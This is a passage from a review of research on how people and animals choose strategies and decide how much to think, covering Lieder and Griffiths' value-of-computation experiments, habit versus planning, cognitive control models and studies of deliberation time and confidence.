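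Lieder and Griffiths (2015) argued in *When to use which heuristic* that SSL and RELACS can explain how people adapt when every problem is the same type, but not how they switch strategies when the types are mixed. In their 2017 article, they simulated eleven environments that mixed two kinds of problem in different proportions. Each of the two available strategies could solve only one kind. As the mixture approached half and half, SSL and RELACS fell to chance because each strategy failed as often as it succeeded. SCADS also fell to chance, because its general associations overrode the specific ones. The feature-based model stayed above 60%.

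These results show what each theory can account for, but a more flexible theory doesn't necessarily describe people better. In one published experiment where each participant saw only one kind of problem, SSL matched the participants' choices more closely than the feature-based model did.

### Habit and planning as two strategies

Animals face a simple form of the same choice. A rat in a familiar maze can turn whichever way has usually led to a reward, or it can think through where each turn leads. Habit is fast, but it takes many trials to adjust when something changes. Planning is slower but can use new information at once.

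Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose a rule for choosing between them. The animal's habits supply an estimate of what each action is worth, along with how uncertain that estimate is. It should plan before relying on the estimate for action *a* if

VPI(*a*) > *R* × τ

VPI(*a*) is the value of perfect information about action *a*, *R* is the average reward per second, and τ is the number of seconds planning takes.

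Suppose a rat estimates from habit that a left turn yields 10 units of food, with no uncertainty, and that a right turn yields either 5 or 13 with equal probability. The right turn averages 9, so without planning the rat goes left. Planning would reveal the right turn's true value. Half the time that would be 13, and the rat would gain 3 units by switching, so planning yields an average gain of 1.5 units. If planning takes two seconds and food has been coming in at half a unit a second, the rat forgoes 1 unit while it plans, and planning is worthwhile. At one unit a second it forgoes 2, so it should follow its habit.

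Practice removes the reason to plan. If more experience narrows the right turn's value to either 8 or 10, planning could not show it to be better than the left turn, so the information is worth nothing. Keramati and colleagues connect this with an old observation that rats pause at a fork and look back and forth between the paths, but do so less often after long training.

The rule also explains why rats trained extensively to press a lever for food keep pressing after the experimenter makes the food unpleasant, while moderately trained rats stop. In the model, extensive training makes the habit's estimate so certain that the rat doesn't plan, and only planning would reveal that the food is no longer worth having. Guillaume Viejo wrote a separate version of the program, listed in ModelDB's *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes*, and reproduced this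 simulation. This confirms that the model behaves as described, but not that rats use the rule.

The main weakness of Keramati and colleagues' rule is that it assumes planning reveals the exact truth. They admit that the rule can choose badly when this is false, for instance just after two options have swapped their rewards and the planner doesn't know it yet. The rule also would not respond if instructions made someone's planning much more accurate, because VPI depends only on how uncertain the habits are. Lieder and Griffiths' model could eventually respond, because it tracks how well each strategy has worked.

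An animal or a person may be able to combine habit and planning instead of choosing between them. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* describes a strategy in which people plan a few steps ahead and then use habit to judge the positions those steps would lead to. The choice is then how far ahead to plan, and people in the study planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure.

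### The objection that people do not optimise

Gerd Gigerenzer and others reject the idea that people optimise under constraints. They argue that finding the ideal balance between accuracy and the time and effort of thinking would be even harder than solving the original problem. In their view, people instead have an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of simple rules that work because they fit the environments in which people use them. They call this fit "ecological rationality".

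One such rule is take-the-best, which is the lexicographic heuristic applied to evidence. For example, a banker deciding which of two companies is the safer borrower would find the most reliable indicator on which they differ, follow it, and ignore everything else. If that indicator is right 95% of the time, it gives odds of 19 to 1. Three independent indicators that are each right 60% of the time give combined odds of only about 3.4 to 1, so they could not overturn it, and reading them would be a waste of time. But if the best indicator is right 75% of the time and the other three are each right 70% of the time, the best one gives odds of 3 to 1 and the other three together give nearly 13 to 1. Take-the-best would then pick the company that is probably riskier whenever the other three all disagreed with the best one.

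Circumstances may also determine which strategy people use. In their cognitive niche theory, Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler argue that most situations rule out many strategies, for example because a person can't remember the information that a strategy needs. If only one strategy remains, the person doesn't need to work out which is best.

Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They argue that the rationality of most heuristics depends on how well they fit the problem, and the VOC measures that fit. In the banker's first case, take-the-best leads to the same choice as weighing all the evidence and takes less time, so its VOC is higher whenever time has any value. In the second case, which strategy has the higher VOC depends on how much a bad loan would cost and what the banker's time is worth. A toolbox of rules does not by itself explain which rule a person will use, so Lieder and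 Griffiths suggest adding their learning mechanism to it.

The theory doesn't assume that people calculate an optimum. The ideal rule for matching strategies to problems is only a standard for comparison, and the person in the model relies on rough predictions learned from experience. This answers the objection that optimising is too hard, but it doesn't show that people keep track of how much their time is worth. In a stable environment, someone who had learned only which rule tends to work could behave in the same way. The two accounts predict different behaviour when time suddenly becomes more valuable, or when an unfamiliar problem combines familiar features in a new way.

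The reply also depends on the researcher's choices. The theory doesn't specify which strategies people have or which features they notice, and a model with a different list of either could make different predictions. The theory also counts only running time against a strategy, so ten seconds of hard mental arithmetic count the same as ten seconds of reading. Lieder and Griffiths propose also counting the working memory that a strategy occupies, which would be more realistic but would give researchers another quantity to estimate.

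## Experiments on which strategy people choose

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* treats it as well established that people use many different strategies and tend to pick ones that suit the problem. How they do this is less clear. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict each strategy's performance from a problem's features, whereas in the rival theories SSL, RELACS and SCADS, people learn from how well each strategy has done so far. Both kinds of learning often lead to the same choice, so an experiment can distinguish them only if it uses problems where they lead to different choices.

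### Choosing how to sort a list

To find such an experiment, Lieder and Griffiths used their measurements of how long 200 people took to carry out cocktail sort and merge sort. They simulated many possible experiments under each theory and chose the design that best separated the theories without taking too long. For this design, their model predicted that over 70% of participants would choose the method that suited the list. SSL, RELACS and SCADS predicted that participants would consistently fail to do so.

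They then recruited 100 participants online. Each person practised on 11 lists, using the method the researchers specified: five lists with cocktail sort, four with merge sort, and then one nearly sorted list of 32 numbers with each method. No practice list had more than 32 numbers, and nobody practised merge sort on a reversed list of more than 16.

The participants next looked at 18 new lists and said which method they would use for each. The long lists had 49 to 64 numbers, much longer than any the participants had practised on. They expected to sort one of the lists afterwards with the method they had picked, so a careless choice could have added several minutes of sorting.

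| Type of list (six of each) | Faster method | Average number for which people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 4.9 (82%) |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 1.8 (30%) |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 1.6 (27%) |

83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster than where it was slower. In simulations of the feature-based model, 70.5% of the simulated participants did so, so people did better than the theory predicted. The best rival was a version of SCADS that reached 59%, after the researchers supplied it with ready-made categories such as "long and reversed" and subtracted a penalty for time from its rewards. None of the other eleven versions of the rival theories reliably beat chance. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so the simulated learners in SSL and RELACS came to prefer it even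 for the long reversed lists.

Lieder and Griffiths also removed parts of their model one at a time. The model no longer matched people's choices without the features or without the trade-off between reward and time, but it matched them just as well without exploration or without separate predictions of reward and time.

The experiment is good evidence that people paid attention to the length and order of the lists, but weaker evidence that they had learned to predict sorting times from experience. Someone who understands cocktail sort can see that a reversed list will need almost every possible swap, without remembering how long any earlier list took. Such reasoning might also explain why the participants did better than the model.

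### Learning to think less, or to think more

If people learn how valuable thinking is, they should think less where it isn't worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths tested this with 100 people who chose among gambles in three four-minute blocks. For each problem, participants could click to see what the gambles paid, pick one without looking, or skip to the next problem. They saw the results of their choices only in the middle block.

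A label showed the range of payoffs. In a quarter of the problems every outcome was worth about 1,000 points, and in another quarter every outcome was a loss of about 1,000. The other problems had either high stakes, from −1,000 to 1,000 points, or low stakes, from −10 to 10.

The best strategy was to pick a gamble at random when every outcome was good and skip all other problems, including the high-stakes ones. A person who spends two seconds on each problem this way earns about 125 points a second. Thinking about a high-stakes problem for ten seconds would mean giving up about 1,250 points, more than any of its gambles could yield.

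Between the first block and the last, the share of problems in which participants looked at any payoffs fell from 37% to 19%. They earned more points per second, while their points per decision did not measurably change. But they didn't adapt completely. Over the whole experiment, they looked at about three payoffs in the average high-stakes problem and half a payoff in the average problem with only losses, although skipping was the better response to both. The simulated learners in the feature-based model also looked at more payoffs when the stakes were high.

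Bored participants would also look at fewer payoffs, so the next experiment gave people a reason to think more. Participants played in an imaginary casino for five blocks of two and a half minutes each. In the first two blocks, half the games had payoffs between −100 and 100 points and half between −10 and 10, so time spent on the smaller games was mostly wasted. From the third block on, games with only losses replaced the larger games, so the smaller games became the only way to win points.

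Between the third block and the fifth, the average number of payoffs people looked at in the smaller games rose from 5.0 to 6.4. In the games with only losses, it fell from 3.0 to 2.5. Neither boredom nor a general increase in effort would explain changes in opposite directions.

Participants also lost fewer points per second, but this is less informative because slowing down could account for much of the improvement. They could not skip a game and lost points in most games, so anyone who played more slowly lost less in the fixed time. Decisions per minute fell by 35% and losses per second by 42%.

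Lieder and Griffiths excluded 57 of the 201 people they recruited for giving implausible estimates of what the games could pay. This also favoured the theory somewhat, because people who have not noticed the payoffs are probably the least likely to adapt to them.

In both experiments the model predicted the direction of the changes but overestimated their size. No version of SSL, RELACS or SCADS reproduced all the main effects of either experiment.

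### Problems that need different strategies

In their last experiment, Lieder and Griffiths asked 100 people to play a banker choosing which of two companies should get a loan. Each person made 100 decisions, based on three to six indicators whose reliability appeared on the screen. Take-the-best gave the right answer in half the problems and the weighted-additive strategy gave it in the other half, so anyone who used only one of them would be right half the time. In the earlier simulations, SSL, RELACS and SCADS fell to chance on this same mixture, but the feature-based model did not.

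People chose in line with the appropriate strategy 76% of the time overall. The rate rose from 70% in the first ten decisions to 80% in the last ten. They improved on the problems that take-the-best solved, while their performance on the others stayed about the same. They were already right 73% of the time on the first decision, before they could have learned anything from the task.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Lieder and Griffiths had 120 people make 30 such decisions each, with less reliable feedback. Participants were right 65% of the time, clearly better than chance. They did not measurably improve, though 30 decisions may have been too few.

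Good performance on mixed problems doesn't prove that people switch strategies. Suppose one indicator is right 90% of the time and favours company A, while three others are right 60%, 57% and 55% of the time and favour company B. Take-the-best correctly picks A. The weighted-additive strategy, as the researchers defined it, adds up the percentages and picks B, by 172 to 90. If the other three are right 87%, 85% and 83% of the time, B is the better choice, and the weighted-additive strategy correctly picks it while take-the-best still picks A.

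A person who multiplied the odds would be right in both cases. The first indicator gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. The other three together give odds for B of about 2.4 to 1 in the first case and about 185 to 1 in the second. This person would use one strategy throughout but appear to switch between two. Lieder and Griffiths concede that a single strategy like this could explain the result, and that the experiment is therefore not definite evidence for their account.

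These experiments can show that people respond to the features of a problem, the value of their time and experience, but not that the mind contains the particular strategies on the researchers' list. The sorting experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers taught participants the two methods and participants said which one they would use, but few everyday decisions are like that.

### Fits to results that were already known

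Lieder and Griffiths used the four experiments to test predictions they had derived from their model. They also simulated three findings that others had already published. This is a weaker test, because they knew the results when they chose which strategies and features to include.

The first finding came from an experiment that Payne, Bettman and Johnson published in 1988. People chose among four gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit and sometimes with none. In some problems one outcome was much more probable than the rest, and in others the probabilities were closer. People concentrated more on the most probable outcome when time was short and when that outcome was much more probable than the others. They received no feedback, so they could not have learned during the experiment which strategy worked best.

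Before simulating this experiment, Lieder and Griffiths trained their model on 1,440 other problems, with ten strategies available. Time pressure then increased its use of quick heuristics by 30%, and a dominant outcome increased it by 44%. SCADS converged on a single strategy during training and kept using it. SSL and RELACS could not explain the finding because they do not distinguish between kinds of problem. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because Lieder and Griffiths had picked their model's features by hand to capture how the 1988 problems differed.

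In a 2006 study, Rieskamp and Otto gave people 168 choices between two investments. Take-the-best was the better strategy throughout for one group, and weighing all the evidence was better for the other. Each group gradually moved towards the strategy that suited its problems.

The feature-based model reproduced this drift, but SSL fitted it more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0018 against 0.0043. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the fits depend on the assumption that people had only these two strategies, and that with a longer list their model would learn more gradually and probably fit better. They may be right, but then the comparison depends heavily on which strategies are listed, and nobody has verified the list.

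The third finding is about how children learn to add. Early in school, many count out both numbers on their fingers and then count the total. Later, more of them count up from the larger number, and eventually most recall the answer. When 200 virtual children each solved 1,000 problems with numbers from 1 to 5, their use of these strategies rose and fell in roughly this order. Virtual children without features went straight from counting everything to recalling the answer, and those without exploration never took up the more efficient ways of counting.

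The simulation also reproduced the finding that children who have just discovered counting up from the larger number are slow to use it on other problems, but generalise it faster after problems like 4 + 25, where every other way of counting takes a very long time.

Lieder and Griffiths gave the virtual children the better methods after 90 and 95 problems instead of having them discover the methods themselves. They chose this timing because real children had taken about that long to discover the methods in an earlier study. Lieder and Griffiths also used the existing SCADS model's account of how children remember sums, and SCADS reproduced the main trends about equally well. They present their simulation as a proof of concept.

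### Higher stakes and higher costs

If people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, they should plan more when a good decision is worth more. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* with a game about space travel. Each round starts at one of two places. Each place offers a choice of two spaceships, one that always goes to a red planet and one that always goes to a purple planet. The planets give treasure in amounts that drift over time.

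Suppose a player starts at the first place, flies to the red planet and finds a lot of treasure. If the next round starts at the second place, someone who plans will take the ship that goes to the red planet from there. A player relying on habit has no reason to choose that ship, because choosing it has not earned them anything. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a person plans from how well they apply what they learned at one place to the other.

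At the start of each round, a cue told the player whether the treasure would be worth the normal amount or five times as much. In an analysis that allowed the stakes to affect every aspect of play, Kool and colleagues gave each of the 98 players a planning score from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). The median was 0.65 at normal stakes and 0.87 at high stakes.

Another 100 people played an older version of the game with the same cues, to test whether people plan more whenever a lot of money is involved, even if planning doesn't help. In that version a ship sometimes goes to the wrong planet and each reward is all or nothing, and planners earn no more than people who rely on habit. The stakes had no reliable effect on planning there, and the difference in their effect between the two experiments was statistically significant. The players had noticed the cues, because when the stakes were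 high, they more consistently chose the option they valued more highly in both versions.

Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that people weigh costs and benefits than either would be alone. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) argue in their review, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, that the results also count against Keramati and colleagues' rule, under which an animal plans when its habits are uncertain enough. The first experiment is compatible with this rule, which predicts more planning when payoffs are multiplied by five because the value of perfect information also grows fivefold while the average reward stays about the same. But the rule assumes that planning reveals the truth, so it also predicts more planning in the older game, which the second experiment did not find.

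The two games differ in more than how much planning increases the reward. Planning in the older game also requires reasoning about chance, so people may have found it too demanding to plan more, whatever stakes were offered. An experiment that varied only the gain from planning would better test whether that gain affects how much people plan.

In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, people again planned more at high stakes. They planned less in blocks where they also had to keep track of the ships' varying destinations. A follow-up by Kool, Gershman and Cushman, *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, found that people treat the complexity of planning as a reason to plan less.

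Higher stakes can slow people's decisions without improving them. People find it easier to act to gain a reward than to avoid a loss, and easier to hold back to avoid a loss than to gain a reward. Psychologists call these tendencies Pavlovian biases. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, participants saw pictures of gems and decided for each one whether to press a button. A red circle marked the trials on which points counted five times as much. Participants took longer on those trials but were no better at overcoming the biases.

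The effort of thinking does not explain every difference between people either. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* used a cost-benefit model of strategy choice to examine how 60 younger and 62 older adults chose among gambles in 105 problems. The older adults used different strategies, but not the simpler ones we would expect if thinking took more effort in old age. A second set of data led to the same conclusion.

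Practice can make a strategy take less effort, which gives another way to test the theory. In *Cost-benefit tradeoff mediates the transition from rule-based to memory-based processing during practice*, people learned two sequences of tasks and then had to say which task came at a given position. At first they did worse at later positions, which suggests they were replaying the sequence from the start. With practice the position mattered less, as if they now recalled the answer directly.

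People might switch from replaying the sequence to recalling the answer as soon as the memory reaches a certain strength, or only when recalling works better overall than replaying. A model based on the advantages and disadvantages of each strategy predicted the switch better than a model with a fixed threshold for memory strength. People also did worse just after the predicted switch, as expected if they had really changed strategies.

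### Picking a strategy or changing one gradually

In all these accounts, people choose among complete strategies they already have. They might instead change a strategy little by little. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *How do people learn how to plan?*, compared the two possibilities in data from 39 people who each planned 31 routes. Every stop on a route had a hidden gain or loss, which a person could reveal for one point. The best approach was to reveal the final stops first, which most people would not initially think to do.

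One model, based on Lieder and Griffiths's theory, learns how well each of 38 complete strategies works and chooses among them. The researchers had identified these strategies from people's clicks. Another model instead estimates the value of revealing each stop from 56 features, such as how uncertain the stop is. It adjusts the weight of each feature after every step, so a strategy can gradually change into a better one.

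The gradual model closely matched the group's average improvement. People who went from a poor strategy to a good one took 7.5 routes on average, while the model that chose among complete strategies took only 2.6. But when Jain and colleagues compared how well the models predicted each person's scores, the model that chose among complete strategies was best for about 15 people, the gradual model for 9, and a model with no learning for about 10.

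The average hid three very different groups:

- 25 people planned well from the beginning.
- 5 people started badly and improved a great deal, from −15 points a route to 40.
- 9 people started badly and stayed that way, still losing points on the average route at the end.

Gradual change best predicted the scores of three of the five people who improved. Those who improved are the most informative about learning, but five people are far too few to settle the question.

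The gradual model also kept planning long after people would have stopped. Jain and colleagues found that adding an extra penalty for each look made its predictions neither better nor worse, but adding a separate rule for when to stop improved them. The rule that fitted the most people was to stop once the best route found so far looked good enough, much like Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer.

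This suggests that people may use one method to decide when to stop and another to decide what to think about next. It doesn't refute the value of computation, since a person who already has a very good route also has little to gain from looking further. With this change, some version of the gradual model best fit 20 of the 39 people, although the comparison now included four versions of that model and only one of the list of strategies.

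Learning from experience may not be enough when there are very many possible strategies. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025) had people play a video game in which they crossed a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about the order of the colours. Players soon found ways to simplify the game, such as stepping only on red tiles, and when the game changed to favour other simplifications, they found those too.

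Mills and colleagues compared two accounts of how people choose strategies. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, people do little calculation at the time of choosing. In the other, people also put limited effort into evaluating possible strategies on the spot. The second account fitted the players better. It would explain how someone can adopt a strategy they have never tried, but it also requires the player to decide how long to spend evaluating strategies, a problem that learning was supposed to avoid.

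## Experiments on attention, conflict and deliberation time

A person asked to name the green ink of the word RED has only a fraction of a second to stop themselves from reading the word aloud, which is too little time to calculate how valuable control would be. Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead learn to predict the value of control from features of the situation. Their Learned Value of Control (LVOC) model is closely related to Lieder and Griffiths's account of strategy choice, but in this model people can also choose how much control to exert, rather than only picking a procedure from a list.

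### Learning how much control is worth

The predicted value is a weighted sum. For a single control signal of intensity *c*, it is

LVOC = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ + *u* × *c* + Σ *v*ₖ*f*ₖ × *c* − cost(*c*) − *r* × *T*

Each *f*ₖ is a feature, such as whether the ink is green, and *T* is the response time. The person learns the weights *w*, *u*, *v* and *r* from experience. The terms in *w* change the value of every control setting equally, so they can't affect how much control the person exerts. The products of features and control can affect it by making control worth more for some stimuli than for others.

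In the Stroop task, the level of control determines how strongly colour naming and word reading drive the response. Suppose correct answers earn money for one ink colour but not for another, and the person has learned that going from no control to full control gains 6 units for the paid colour and 3 for the unpaid one, before costs. If we ignore response time and use the exponential cost curve that best fitted one Stroop experiment, the best level of control is about 0.83 for the paid colour and 0.40 for the unpaid one.

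After each trial, the model updates the weights by Bayesian regression. To choose a setting, it draws two plausible sets of weights and averages them, a variant of Thompson sampling. It then adjusts the previous trial's setting step by step until the predicted value stops rising. This implies that people under time pressure should stay closer to their previous level of control, even when the task has changed.

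Lieder and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. In the first, associative learning, a larger reward than expected strengthens the link between a stimulus and a control setting, and a smaller one weakens it. The second, win-stay lose-shift, repeats a setting that just succeeded and switches at random after a failure.

### Five published experiments

Lieder and colleagues simulated five experiments that others had already published, so they could design the model knowing the results.

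The first, by Lin, Lu and He (2016), was a visual search task. Participants saw a T and three Ls, all rotated, and had to report the orientation of the T. Each letter was in a circle of a different colour. The circles appeared before the letters, so participants could look at a promising one in advance. During training the T was always in the green circle, and participants got faster at finding it. In the test the T was equally likely to be in any circle. Participants were then slower when it was not in the green one, but this difference gradually faded.

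In the simulation, each look takes 98 milliseconds and the rest of the trial takes 319. Someone who searches the four circles in random order looks at two and a half on average, which takes 564 milliseconds in total. Someone who has learned to start with green takes 417 milliseconds when the T is at green and an average of 613 when it is elsewhere. The model reproduced the main pattern, but not how slowly participants learned and how quickly they unlearned. Lieder and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate after a change would capture both.

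Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff (2010) used a Stroop task with four ink colours, two of which earned money for correct answers. When the word named a different colour, participants learned to name the paid colours faster and more accurately than the unpaid ones. In the fitted model, response times were 541 milliseconds for paid colours and 691 for unpaid ones, with error rates of 4.9% and 11.8%. Lieder and colleagues report extremely small *p*-values for these differences, but they calculated them from almost a million simulated trials, so the *p*-values confirm only what the model predicts.

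In a flanker task by Braem and colleagues (2012), participants named the colour of a central square while ignoring the squares on either side, which either matched or clashed with it. Participants were paid for correct answers on a random quarter of the trials. When the squares matched, participants responded 27 milliseconds faster after a paid matching trial than after a paid clashing one.

The LVOC model explains this by the control people were using when they earned the reward. They exert more control on clashes, so a reward for a clash reinforces high control, and a reward for a match reinforces low control. High control then slows people down on the next match because it makes them ignore the helpful outer squares. But the model predicts a difference of only 7 milliseconds. It also predicts a larger effect in people who are more sensitive to reward, as Braem and colleagues had found.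 Lieder and colleagues used that finding when they fitted the model, so it is not independent support.

The last two experiments tested whether people learn which stimuli require control. Bugg, Jacoby and Toth (2008) used a Stroop task in which some words usually clashed with their ink color and others usually matched it. People responded to clashes faster and more accurately when the word was one that usually clashed. To the researchers' surprise, a font that also indicated how likely a clash was did not help. The LVOC model predicts this because the font adds no information. Lieder and colleagues compare this result to blocking in animal learning, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that comes with the light.

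Bugg, Jacoby and Chanani (2011) printed animal names over pictures of animals, and participants named the animal in the picture. For some species, such as cats and dogs, the printed name was usually wrong, and for others, such as birds and fish, it was usually right. Participants then saw new pictures of the same species. When the printed name was wrong, they responded faster to the species whose printed names had usually been wrong before, so they had learned about the species and not just about particular pictures. In the fitted model, this advantage was 24 milliseconds.

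The table compares the models on the three experiments for which Lieder and colleagues report scores. Lower scores are better on both measures. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises models for extra parameters.

| Experiment | LVOC | Associative learning | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search (BIC) | 1,818 | 9,763 | 3,450 |
| Paid ink colours (BIC) | 45 | 1,334 | 2,455 |
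| Flanker task (mean squared error) | 1.35 | 3.33 | 19.4 |

Win-stay lose-shift does badly with the ink colours because it ignores the current stimulus, so it can't apply more control to one colour than to another. Associative learning, a more serious rival, reproduced the direction of the effect of pay in the Stroop task but not its size. Part of its disadvantage may be that both rivals could only turn control fully on or off in the Stroop and flanker simulations, a restriction that has nothing to do with learning.

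Lieder and colleagues report no such comparison for the two experiments by Bugg and colleagues, where associative learning might have done well. The associative rule compares each reward with the combined prediction from all the features present, so it would also learn less from a redundant font. It could transfer what it had learned to new pictures of cats if "cat" was one of its features.

Predicting people's mistakes is a more demanding test. If people add up the evidence from separate features, they should make mistakes when the right response depends on a combination of features. Bustamante, Lieder and others tested this in 2017. Participants learned that certain ink colours meant they should name the colour, and then that certain words meant the same. In the test, they had to name the colour if only one of these cues was present, but read the word if both were. A weighted sum gives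 colour naming its highest value when both cues are present, even though it is then the wrong response. Participants tended to name the colour when they saw both cues, although this was harder and less rewarding than reading the word.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Concentrating harder or taking longer can improve a decision. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) studied how long people and monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots before reporting its direction. The share of dots moving together ranged from about half on the easiest trials to none on the hardest, and the observer did not know in advance how hard a trial would be.

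At each moment, the observer can choose either direction or keep watching. Let *g* be the observer's belief that the first direction is correct, and *c*(*t*) the cost of watching per second at time *t*. The value of the situation is then

V(*g*, *t*) = max{value of choosing direction 1, value of choosing direction 2, E[V(*g*′, *t* + δ*t*)] − *c*(*t*) × δ*t*}

where *g*′ is the belief a moment later. This is the Bellman equation from the bus problem, with two changes: evidence arrives continuously, and its cost can change. If answering sooner also brings the next trial sooner, the observer must subtract the average reward rate for each second of watching as well. The solution is a pair of boundaries. The observer keeps watching while the belief lies between them, and answers when it reaches one.

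The same amount of evidence is less convincing if it took longer to accumulate. Let *x* be the evidence for one direction minus the evidence for the other. If motion strengths follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability that the leading direction is correct after time *t* is Φ(*x*/√(*t* + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1.5 is 86% likely to be correct after one unit of time but only 69% likely after eight, because a slow build-up suggests that the motion is weak.

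Drugowitsch and colleagues used this theory to estimate the cost of watching from observers' answers. At a boundary, answering now and continuing to watch are worth the same. Suppose an observer answers when 80% sure, although another second would have raised the chance of being right to 84% on average. That second must then cost about 4% of the value of a correct answer. The researchers estimated how sure observers were from the accuracy of answers given at each time.

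They applied the method to two monkeys, with more than 6,000 trials between them, and six people with about 560 trials each. The estimated cost was roughly constant for a short time and then rose. A model with boundaries that changed over time fitted the data from all eight subjects better than one with fixed boundaries. The model with changing boundaries accounted for about 96% of the variation in people's average accuracy and response times across levels of difficulty, and 99% in the monkeys' averages.

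The method assumes that the observers stopped at the best time and finds the cost that would make this true, so the close fit does not prove that they did. The observers' pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers had to guess how much the observers minded mistakes. They tried several penalties and found the same general pattern. Researchers can avoid having to assume that observers stop at the best time by changing the cost themselves, as Kira and colleagues did in another moving-dot task.

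Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, extended the approach to choices with no objectively correct answer, such as what to have for lunch. Each extra second of thought makes the diner worse off, perhaps because the waiter walks past again or the diner will be late for a meeting. Bénon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The online metacognitive control of decisions*, explain that in this kind of model, the diner should choose once the estimated difference in value between the options reaches a threshold that falls over time. If people decide this way, they should always be less confident in slower decisions, but experiments don't always find this.

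### Thinking until a choice feels right

A diner comparing two dishes may also discover while thinking that they like one less than they supposed. Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, built a model around this possibility. Its decision maker begins with a quick estimate of each option's value and some uncertainty about it. Confidence is the probability that the preferred option really is the better one. The decision maker then chooses the amount of effort, *z*, that maximises

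*R* × expected confidence after effort *z* − α × *z*

where *R* is the importance of being confident and α is the cost of one unit of effort.

If the estimates for two dishes are one point apart and each has a variance of 1, confidence is 76%. If thinking halves both variances without moving the estimates, confidence rises to 84%. Thinking can also move the estimates, though the decision maker can't predict in which direction. If the estimates start out equal, a shift in either direction creates a gap and so increases confidence. If one is much higher, a shift is unlikely to change the choice, and confidence has little room to rise. The model therefore predicts more effort when the options are close or their values are uncertain, as long as the effort can help.

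Lee and Daunizeau tested these predictions with 41 people and 148 foods. Participants first rated how much they liked each food and how certain they were. They then chose between pairs of foods, reporting after each choice how confident they were and how much they had thought about it. Finally, they rated all the foods again. Of the 74 choices, 60 were ordinary. In another seven, participants knew they would have to eat the food they chose, and in the remaining seven they lost 20 euro cents for every second they took.

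The table shows how the results varied with participants' initial ratings. A weight of −0.16 for response time means that when the difference between two ratings was one standard deviation larger, log response time was 0.16 standard deviations lower.

| Measure | Larger difference in liking | Greater certainty about liking |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Reported effort | −0.21 | −0.05 |
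| Confidence in the choice | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Changes of mind | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Increase in the chosen food's lead | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Gain in certainty | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.61 |

These results match the model's predictions, except that a larger difference in liking did not significantly reduce the gain in certainty. The −0.61 is probably too large in magnitude, because people who gave unusually low certainty ratings the first time would tend to give higher ones the second time anyway.

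The results for the special choices also mostly matched the predictions. Participants took longer and reported more effort when they had to eat the food. They answered faster when time cost them money, but did not report less effort. They may have thought harder for a shorter time, which the model can't represent because it treats effort as a single quantity.

Lee and Daunizeau also fitted the model to each person's confidence and changes in ratings, and used the result to predict response times and reported effort. They then did the reverse. Both sets of predictions were better than chance, which is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to all the measures together. But the model captured only 81% of the variation that simple linear regressions on the same ratings could explain.

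The evidence that people reconsidered their preferences while choosing is less clear. In 14.5% of choices, participants picked the food they had rated lower at first but rated higher afterwards, which Lee and Daunizeau count as a change of mind. Choices that went against both sets of ratings, which they count as errors, were only 2.3 percentage points less common. Noisy ratings can also make the chosen food appear to gain value, even if nobody's preferences change. Lee and Daunizeau reply that this apparent gain was larger here than in an earlier control condition, where people chose only after giving both sets of ratings.

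### Monitoring confidence along the way

In the 2021 model, the decision maker chooses an amount of effort before starting to think. A diner would therefore keep thinking for the planned time even if the answer became obvious after a second. Bénon and colleagues replaced this plan with a rule to stop once confidence reaches a threshold. They calculated the best threshold for each moment by working backwards from the time when the decision maker runs out of resources.

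The threshold can rise or fall over time, depending on how effort grows as thinking continues. If each additional second of thought takes more effort than the last, the threshold eventually falls, so slow decisions end with less confidence even among equally hard choices. In simulations with 200 sets of parameters, the new rule usually reached higher confidence with less effort than a plan fixed in advance.

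To use the rule, a decision maker needs to monitor only their confidence, not how their brain works out what each option is worth. Bénon and colleagues tested the rule on two very different processes. In one, the decision maker averages many noisy impressions of an option's value, and in the other, they consider its attributes one at a time, such as taste and then healthiness. The rule came close to the ideal policy for both. The decision maker does need a rough idea of how much effort helps, which Bénon and colleagues expect people to learn within a few trials.

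Bénon and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the same 41 people. A larger difference in ratings went with more confidence when participants chose the food they had rated higher, and with less confidence when they chose the other food. The simulations had produced this reversal, but with some settings for the cost of effort it disappeared when the simulated decision maker considered attributes one at a time. The reversal therefore can't be a decisive test of the theory.

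In the theory of the value of computation, the usual benefit of thinking is a better choice, not confidence. The woman in the hall recalls trips because a better choice is worth money to her. If arriving on time were worth 36 cents instead of $36, knowing whether the bus was reliable would be worth at most 3 cents, and she would not spend 25 cents to recall a trip. But if her aim were confidence, she would recall as many trips as before, unless *R* also fell. Lee and Daunizeau leave open what determines *R*.

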